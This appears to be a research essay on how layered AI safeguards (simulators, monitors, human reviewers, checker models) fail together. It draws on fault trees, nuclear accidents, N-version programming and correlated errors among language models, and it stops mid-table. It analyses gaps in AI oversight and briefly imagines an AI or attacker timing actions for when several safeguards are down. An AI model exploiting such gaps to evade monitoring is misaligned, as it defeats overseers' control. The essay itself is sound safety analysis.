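If each fault affects 80% of clocks, the two figures swap. Blaming the plugs alone then means believing that the gears and the winding are both fine, which is unusual for these clocks. Participants still favored the single cause more than these figures justify, but they favored it less when the experimenters made the absent faults seem relevant. Similarly, when safeguards are weak, someone who blames a blackout entirely on the launch race is assuming that the disk wasn't full and the map wasn't outdated. If such faults are common, that assumption may be the least likely part of the story.

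### Explaining and forecasting

Most of Lombrozo's participants were students at an elite university, but adults recruited online in the United States show the same preference for a single cause. A more serious limitation is that Treda is already ill, so participants only have to compare two explanations of a known outcome, whereas a threat modeller has to judge how likely an outcome is. Someone can favour the single cause too strongly and still overestimate the chance of the coincidence.

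There is some evidence that people favour a single cause when explaining symptoms but also overestimate the chance of two causes coinciding. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), 233 people strongly favoured a single disease over a pair of diseases as the explanation for a patient's symptoms. They were then asked about an alien picked at random, which might not be ill at all. On average, they gave a 33% chance that it had the single disease and a 23% chance that it had both of the others, though they knew nothing that set the three diseases apart. If each disease has a 33% chance and they are independent, the pair should get 11%, or about 18% after allowing for how much people's answers varied. Their estimate for the pair was therefore too high, as were the estimates Fischhoff's participants gave for the dials.

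Johnson and colleagues asked participants for the probabilities of explanations with one, two and three diseases, and the average answers were 68%, 21% and 13%. If each disease affected 10% of the population, the right answers would be about 90%, 9% and 1%. The participants had no such figures, but their answers give little reason to think that people dismiss a triple coincidence.

The experimenters also supplied the possible causes in all these puzzles. Lombrozo suggests that people who must think of explanations themselves may notice that one known cause is enough and never consider a combination. If so, the preference for simplicity would be stronger outside the laboratory, and people would leave coincidences out as well as rank them too low.

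### Doctors and Hickam's dictum

Doctors have argued about this choice for decades. By Occam's razor, they should look for one diagnosis that explains all of a patient's symptoms. The usual reply is Hickam's dictum, "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases" (quoted in Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024, *Hickam's Dictum*).

*Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis*, a case report from emergency medicine, describes a real patient who had chest pain, struggled to breathe and vomited blood. Together these symptoms suggested a ruptured oesophagus, but the patient turned out to have a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper gut at the same time.

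Aberegg and colleagues tried to find out how common this is. MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam’s Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* reports that they examined 220 published case records and clinical problem-solving reports from 2017 to 2023, and that all had a unifying diagnosis. They also collected articles that invoked Hickam's dictum or challenged Occam's razor. In 40% of the multiple diagnoses in those articles, the diseases were causally linked, and in almost a third, one was a condition the patient was already known to have. According to Newswise's summary of the study, independent diseases that each caused symptoms were rare. Of 265 physicians surveyed, 79% considered this the least likely kind of multiple diagnosis.

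This supports the view that unified stories are usually right, with two qualifications. First, a unifying diagnosis can include several diseases if a causal path connects them, so it corresponds to the launch race and not to a single broken safeguard. Second, the case records are not a random sample. Finding none in 220 randomly chosen cases would suggest a true rate below about 1.4%, but journals choose cases for their teaching value, and a case with a single explanation may teach better than one with three unrelated illnesses.

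By contrast, *Comorbidity in primary care*, a study of family-practice data from three populations, concludes that most illnesses that occur in the same patient probably do so by chance. The two findings are compatible because many patients have unrelated conditions that never combine to produce one puzzling illness. A company could likewise have several unrelated faults at any given time and almost never have the particular combination that causes a blackout.

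Doctors may also miss some of the coincidences. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched videos of actors playing patients with several diseases, and found the diseases harder to detect the less related they were. MDedge cites research in which older patients with a chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely than similar patients without it to receive treatment for an unrelated condition. Some of that gap could come from doctors deciding to treat the more serious illness first. But if doctors never noticed some of the unrelated conditions, those would be missing from the published cases too, so counting those cases would make coincidences look rarer than they are.

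## Fault trees and nuclear reactors

An engineer designing a dangerous machine, unlike a doctor with symptoms to explain, has to find out before an accident happens which combinations of faults could cause one. Many engineers use fault tree analysis for this. A standard guide is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

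To build a fault tree, the analyst assumes that an accident has happened and works backwards, identifying its direct causes, then the causes of those, down to simple faults such as a stuck valve. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

### A small example

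Suppose that the simulator and the monitor in the blackout example run on the same server, and that a command passes any check that doesn't respond. A blackout then requires all four of the following:

- The agent gives a bad command, because its training data has a mislabelled entry.
- The simulator misses it, because its map is outdated or the server is down.
- The monitor misses it, because its disk is full or the server is down.
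- The engineer approves it, because they are reading the wrong browser tab.

An AND gate joins the four lines, and an OR gate joins the alternatives within the second and third. From this the analyst works out the minimal cut sets. The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, defines a minimal cut set as a necessary and sufficient list of failed components that causes the system to fail. In other words, if any fault on the list were absent, the others would not cause the accident. This tree has two:

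1. mislabelled entry, wrong tab, server down
2. mislabelled entry, wrong tab, outdated map, full disk

If the server is down 1% of the time, each of the other faults is present 5% of the time, and all five are independent, the first set has a probability of 25 in a million and the second about 6 in a million, for a total of about 31 in a million. An inspector who measured the simulator and the monitor separately would find that each fails about 6% of the time. If the inspector treated those failures as independent, they would calculate a total of about 9 in a million, less than a third of the true figure.

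The second set is the full-disk accident. The analyst found it without a story about why a mislabelled entry and a full disk would occur together, because the gates generate every combination of the listed faults. In the first set, one shared cause disables two safeguards and two unrelated faults disable the rest.

A large system has too many combinations of faults to examine by hand. A hundred possible faults give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and nearly four million sets of four. Only some of these are cut sets, but analysts still commonly discard the cut sets with a calculated probability below some cut-off. Coincidences of many independent faults tend to be discarded first, because multiplying several small probabilities gives a tiny one. *Can We Trust PSA?* (probabilistic safety assessment) compared the usual calculation from minimal cut sets with another method, and found that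 the usual one gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns against believing very small calculated probabilities of failure. In its example, an engineer duplicates parts until the chance of failure inside the system is 1 in a million, but leaves out events beyond the system's boundary that have a chance of 1 in 10,000. According to the handbook, a result such as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail in some other way, at a much higher rate. So although a fault tree can reveal a coincidence that no storyteller would have chosen, it can do so only among faults that somebody has listed.

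### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large test of these methods on nuclear power was the US Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published in October 1975. The team studied two American reactors. They used event trees to trace possible accidents, starting from an event such as a broken pipe and branching on whether each safety system worked. They then used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail. Each accident therefore followed a sequence, as a story does, but the failures in it could have unrelated causes.

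*Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975), a thesis by one of the study's fault-tree analysts, outlines how the team calculated the time a safety system would be unavailable. The team counted hardware faults, maintenance, testing and human error separately. A calculation in the *Fault Tree Handbook* shows that routine testing can matter more than hardware faults. If hardware faults give a system a 1-in-a-million chance of being down, but technicians switch it off for five minutes every month to check it, the checks make it unavailable about 1 part in 10,000 of the time, roughly a hundred times as much as the hardware faults do.

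The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main worry. This is some evidence that listing combinations of failures can correct a preference for the most striking story.

The team knew that failures might not be independent. When the team suspected a link but could not measure it, it often took the geometric mean of the joint failure rates under independence and complete dependence. For two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts, those rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the estimate is 1 in 1,000. This gives some weight to shared causes, but the size of the correction comes from a convention rather than from counting failures.

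### A fire and a critical review

Seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown how large the correction might need to be. A worker checking for air leaks around electrical cables with a candle set fire to the sealing foam. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) uses the fire as an example of what engineers then called common-mode failure. The cables for the plant's safety systems ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency core-cooling systems. The operators kept the core covered using other pumps.

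A fault tree can represent a common cause if the analyst thinks of it. An analyst who had thought of a cable fire could have put it under all five systems, and the tree would then have shown that one fault could disable them all. Browns Ferry is therefore evidence that safeguards mostly fail together for shared reasons, but it is also a warning that people can overlook shared reasons as easily as coincidences.

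In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Reactor Safety Study for the Commission. The group supported the method but not the precision of the results. Slovic and colleagues quote its conclusion that "we are certain that the error bands are understated". The group's reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. It could not say whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, so its review does not show that the study underrated joint failures.

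Slovic and colleagues add a psychological reason to doubt the study, which asked for ranges in a way that makes people overconfident in experiments. Ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time miss it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%.

They also quote the physicist John Holdren, who argued that a reactor analysis is so likely to contain a serious error that a tiny calculated probability is meaningless. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has missed something that makes the risk 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the calculated figure. The same argument applies to the figure of 6 in a million for the full-disk accident. That analysis could have missed a shared cause or another coincidence.

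### The beta factor

Engineers needed a way to allow for shared causes that they couldn't name. One of the simplest is the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It assumes that a fixed share of a part's failures, called beta (β), comes from causes that disable all its duplicates as well. If each part fails with probability Q, the chance that two duplicates both fail is approximately

((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q.

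The first term is the chance that both parts fail independently, and the second is the chance that a shared cause makes both fail. If each part fails once in 100 attempts and β is 10%, the chance that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108, which is nearly 11 times the chance if the parts always failed independently.

Estimates of β from US reactor experience mostly range from about 3% to 20%, depending on the type of part, and analysts often start with 10% when they have no better estimate. The table shows the formula's results for parts that each fail once in 100 attempts.

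| β | Both of two parts fail, per million attempts | Share of those due to coincidence | All four of four parts fail, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 3% | 394 | 24% | 300 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 7% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2,064 | 3% | 2,000 |

With a low β, coincidence still accounts for nearly a quarter of joint failures when there are two parts, but almost none when there are four. The third and fourth parts add hardly any protection because the shared causes disable them too. If four safeguards each failed 5% of the time and β were 10%, all four would fail together about 1 time in 200, and only about 1 in 1,200 of those joint failures would be a coincidence.

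An example in the *Fault Tree Handbook* shows how a small share of failures can dominate a system's failure rate without any shared cause. Two amplifiers back each other up, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But one failure in ten is of a kind that may bring down the whole system by itself, such as a short circuit. Counting those gives a system failure rate of 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times as high.

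Data on duplicate parts are the best evidence from engineering for the opposing view. They come from counted failures rather than a sense of what makes a good story. But the parts usually share a design, a manufacturer and a maintenance crew. Identical copies of a program share even more, including all their bugs. A simulator, a monitor and a human engineer have less in common than duplicate parts do, so a β measured on pumps may be too high for them. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every duplicate, which exaggerates the danger when a cause affects only some of them.

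### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is often presented as a run of bad luck. At about four in the morning, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started up, but no water got through because valves in both emergency lines were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. An operator noticed the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

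Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor had risen and a relief valve had opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators saw that the light was out and thought the valve was shut.

Emergency injection pumps started automatically and began to replace the escaping water. The operators sharply reduced the flow because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had learned in training not to let it fill completely. The open valve made the level look high even though the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half the core melted.

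| Failure | When it began | Connection with the others |
|---|---|---|
| The main water pumps stop | That morning | Sets off the accident; unrelated to the closed valves |
| The valves in both emergency lines are closed | Earlier, unnoticed | The same test probably explains both; unrelated to the relief valve |
| The relief valve sticks open | When needed | Unrelated to the closed valves |
| The light shows the signal, not the valve's position | Before the accident | A design fault that hides the stuck valve |
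| The operators reduce the cooling water | That morning | Results from the misleading readings and the training |

The closed valves and the stuck valve look like a true coincidence, but the last two failures do not. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to inadequate training and poor control-room design, which are shared causes of many errors. Poor management might also explain both the closed valves and the poor training, in which case even less of the accident was coincidence.

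The most coincidental failure, the eight minutes without emergency water, was probably not necessary for the disaster. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it distracted the operators but did not significantly affect the outcome. The failures that did matter had occurred together before. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the cooling water in the same way. That reactor was running at low power, and an operator stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. A link between these failures explains why they occurred together twice in 18 months better than chance does.

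Three Mile Island therefore gives less support to the worry about coincidences than a simple list of its failures suggests. It does show how latent failures make coincidences more likely. Take three backup parts that each develop a hidden fault about once in ten years. If technicians inspect each part once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so each part is broken about 5% of the time. If they inspect it every month, the average is half a month, or about 0.4% of the time. The chance that all three are broken at a random moment is

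- about 1 in 8,000 with yearly inspections
- about 1 in 14 million with monthly inspections.

This assumes that the faults are independent and the three inspection schedules are unrelated. Checking 12 times as often then makes the triple coincidence about 1,700 times rarer, because each part is out of service for a twelfth as much time. The emergency valves had probably been closed for only two days, so even a brief latent failure can be enough.

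Inspections also complicate the distinction between chance and common cause. If a company stops checking its equipment, hidden faults last longer and overlap much more often, even though each began for its own reason. To someone who doesn't know how often the company inspects, the faults are no longer independent, because finding one makes it more likely that the company is careless and has other hidden faults. If nobody at the power company had checked anything for months, that neglect would have given the full-disk accident a coherent story.

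After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees, fault trees and estimates of harm. Other industries took longer to adopt it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from making others until the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

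### Branches that nobody drew

A fault tree protects against a preference for good stories only if the analyst lists the right faults. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some are missing. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 failures to start each branch would cause. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw it with three of the named branches removed.

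Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The table uses Slovic and colleagues' figures for the students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The fourth column adds the shares that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
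|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The students in the first row moved only about 16% of the missing probability to "other". Most of the rest went to the branches they could see, so that, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

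Expertise reduces the error but does not remove it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability for the same branches. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics judging the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not correct fully. Managers in the hospitality industry made the same mistake with a tree about a failing restaurant.

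The experimenters also asked people directly to consider how complete the tree was, which helped only partly. Naming the missing branch worked much better. When a branch appeared without details, people could accurately estimate how troublesome it would look when fully described. This suggests that an AI threat model with the line "several unrelated safeguards happen to be down" might get readers to consider that possibility even without a scenario.

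Naming possible problems can also push estimates too high. Students attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing all the improbable ways buried nuclear waste could escape, but leaves the audience thinking that a surprising number of things could go wrong.

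*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree: the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Such trust would be fairly sensible. A reader of an AI threat model may likewise assume that an expert would have mentioned coincident failures if they were important, and an expert who left them out for convenience would then mislead that reader.

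Each removed branch, such as a flat battery, could stop a car by itself, so none was a coincidence. Like the flood forecasts, these experiments show that people overlook causes nobody mentions, but they don't show that people overlook coincidences more often than other causes.

Experts may also find it hard to tell when something is missing from a fault tree. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) argues that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of similar trees and what they tended to omit. To learn such patterns, people need many similar problems and reliable feedback on their answers. AI risk researchers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

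### Perfect storms

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell has argued that people too often treat rare combinations as unforeseeable. *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, represented by black swans, from uncertainty due to randomness, represented by perfect storms. According to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), a Stanford news release about the article, she considers true black swans extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of few examples. A perfect storm combines events that people have seen before, so an analyst can estimate its probability even if the combination has never occurred.

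The term "perfect storm" comes from the weather off New England in October 1991, when three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have one after another. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, defines failure scenarios as possible conjunctions of events, including technical faults, human actions and outside events that affect a whole system. This definition does not require one event to cause the next. She also writes that a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit, which would let readers challenge it.

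But Paté-Cornell worries more about hidden links between failures than about pure chance. She criticises qualitative analysis because it usually ignores dependencies, so the real risk may be much greater than independence implies. She makes the same point about the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In her view, the plant's designers had ignored historical precedents, including earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that produced waves similar to those of 2011. Some people called the disaster a perfect storm of mishaps, but an earthquake and a tsunami are hardly a coincidence, since one causes the other.

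### Risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear method for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm, and rate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

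One of the techniques, bottleneck analysis, varies one aspect at a time. For example, the assessor imagines the AI's reasoning ability at the highest level it could plausibly reach, holds everything else constant, and asks what new harms become possible. This helps find dangerous capabilities, but it is nearly the opposite of searching for coincident failures. A second technique looks for harms that arise from competence, incompetence, or both together, as when an AI skilfully carries out an unsafe plan.

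The third technique, aspect interaction analysis, does look for combinations. Assessors ask how a risk from one aspect might interact with or amplify a risk from another. For example, an AI that knows a lot about computer security might be harmless until someone gives it access to a live network. But these are combinations of things the system can do or reach, whereas a minimal cut set is a combination of things that have failed. Those failures also need not amplify each other, as when a full disk coincides with a mislabelled entry.

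Wisakanto and colleagues give reasons for not simply copying fault trees. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. An AI system may also fail in new ways that nobody has put on a diagram. These are good objections to drawing a fault tree of the AI itself, but they are weaker for the safeguards around it, many of which consist of ordinary servers, disks, software and people. Paté-Cornell notes that the designers of the first nuclear power plants could draw on experience with submarine reactors. An AI company could similarly borrow failure rates for servers and human checks from other industries.

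A fault tree of the safeguards would still not account for an AI or a human attacker that looks for moments when several of them are down, but it could show which faults would have to coincide and how long each might go unnoticed. An assessor could use such a tree alongside the list of aspects. Its inputs would be the bad command and the faults in the simulator, the monitor and the engineer's screen.

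## How often redundant programs and AI safeguards fail together

Anyone who draws a fault tree of an AI company's safeguards has to estimate how often those safeguards fail together. Failure records for pumps and valves are only a rough guide. Pumps wear out, whereas a program usually fails because a programmer made a mistake, and different programmers can make the same one.

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a way to protect critical software through redundancy. N teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another, a computer runs all N programs, and the system uses the majority answer. Early estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

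### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Working at two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

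Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening on a given input would be 1 minus the chance that no program fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at 127 in a million. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

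The discrepancy is far greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would produce fewer than one such input. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Across groups of all sizes, chance could explain at most about a tenth of the joint failures.

Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, as did programs by students on the same course, who might have learned the same bad habits. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs on which one from Virginia failed.

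About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, several programmers overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

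### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to these conclusions. They argued that Knight and Leveson's students had not followed a rigorous development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults discovered before acceptance.

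Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their own experiment had seemed unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the rival study had tested for independence.

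The reply gives one side of the argument, but it also reports a result that is hard to blame on Knight and Leveson's methods. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from another experiment and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, not that redundancy was useless. When they combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

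### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that mishandles an input will normally do so every time. Chance enters because nobody knows which input will come next. Eckhardt and Lee also treat who writes the program as a matter of chance. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near 0, and one that nearly every programmer's program would fail on has a θ near 1.

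Now pick two programmers at random and have them work separately. On a given input each program fails with probability θ. Neither programmer influences the other, so both programs fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs, and writing E for the average, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives

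P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the product rule predicts from the average failure rate. The second term is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and defeat 1% of programs, while the other 10% are hard and defeat 41%. Each program then fails 5% of the time overall, like the safeguards in the blackout example. In a million inputs, the average results for two programs are:

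| Kind of input | Number | Each program fails on | Both programs fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900,000 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Hard | 100,000 | 41,000 | 16,810 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 16,900 |

The product rule predicts 2,500 joint failures, but the true figure is nearly seven times as high. For four programs, the rule predicts about 6 in a million, but the true figure is about 2,800.

These failures are due partly to a shared cause, the hard input, and partly to chance. Unlike a launch race, which disables every safeguard, the hard input causes fewer than half of all programs to fail, and whether a second program fails once the first has failed still depends on chance.

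### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that developing the programs by deliberately different methods can make joint failures less likely.

If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, the same reasoning gives

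P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If, in the example, a different 10% of inputs are hard for method B, both programs fail on only about 900 inputs in a million, compared with 2,500 if their failures were independent.

In the blackout example, a command that the simulator mishandles may likewise be obvious to the engineer. But a company can't assume that its safeguards are prone to fail on different inputs, and it can't test this assumption when the safeguards are very reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. If two programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs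 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in ten billion, so testers would need tens of billions of inputs to see even a few joint failures.

### AI agents repeat the experiment

For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 programs never failed.

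Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In many of the faulty programs, the agent had made the same geometrical mistake. It needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but it used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different language or a different company's agent often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

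Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement is due to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Those 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. Voting works well when one program makes mistakes that the other two don't, because they outvote it, but it offers no protection when two programs in the group make the same mistake.

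### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, which helps only if the second model notices the first one's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

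| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and again found that the models' departures from human ratings were correlated. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

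These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often both fail. As models improve, the total number of shared errors can fall even while the remaining errors become more alike. Two models can also choose the same tempting wrong option for different reasons, but a checker that shares a mistake will approve it whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because of such shared mistakes.

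Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they seem alike without sharing any weakness. The measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

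The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and higher for models that agree more. It also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the trend.

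### When every model is wrong

Defence in depth depends on how often every model fails at once, which figures for pairs of models don't show. For example, three safeguards could each fail half the time, with the first two independent of each other. If the third fails only when exactly one of the others does, any two of the three are independent, but the three never all fail together. If the third instead fails whenever the first two both fail or both work, any two are still independent, but all three fail together 25% of the time.

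Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in data on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong on that problem.

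Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. For a group of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

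k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli also estimated that only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy came from items that people disagreed about. Items that are hard for people may not be hard for language models, so this estimate doesn't rule out the kind of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe.

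How much these correlations matter depends on how a company combines its models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. If one objection were enough to stop a harmful action, the safeguard would fail only when every model missed the problem. It would also raise many false alarms, since a model can object when nothing is wrong.

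Choosing models from different families did little to reduce how often two models accepted the same false claim in a study of 15 models and five sets of claims (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

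### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The programs and models in these studies were all doing the same job. Dung and Mai compare techniques that differ more, although all seven are ways of building or training an AI system so that it behaves safely:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to get better ratings.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
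- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger system.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty and alter them.
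- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether it could fail under each of seven conditions. They answered yes, no or unclear by reasoning from the research literature. The table shows how many times they gave each answer.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
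| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
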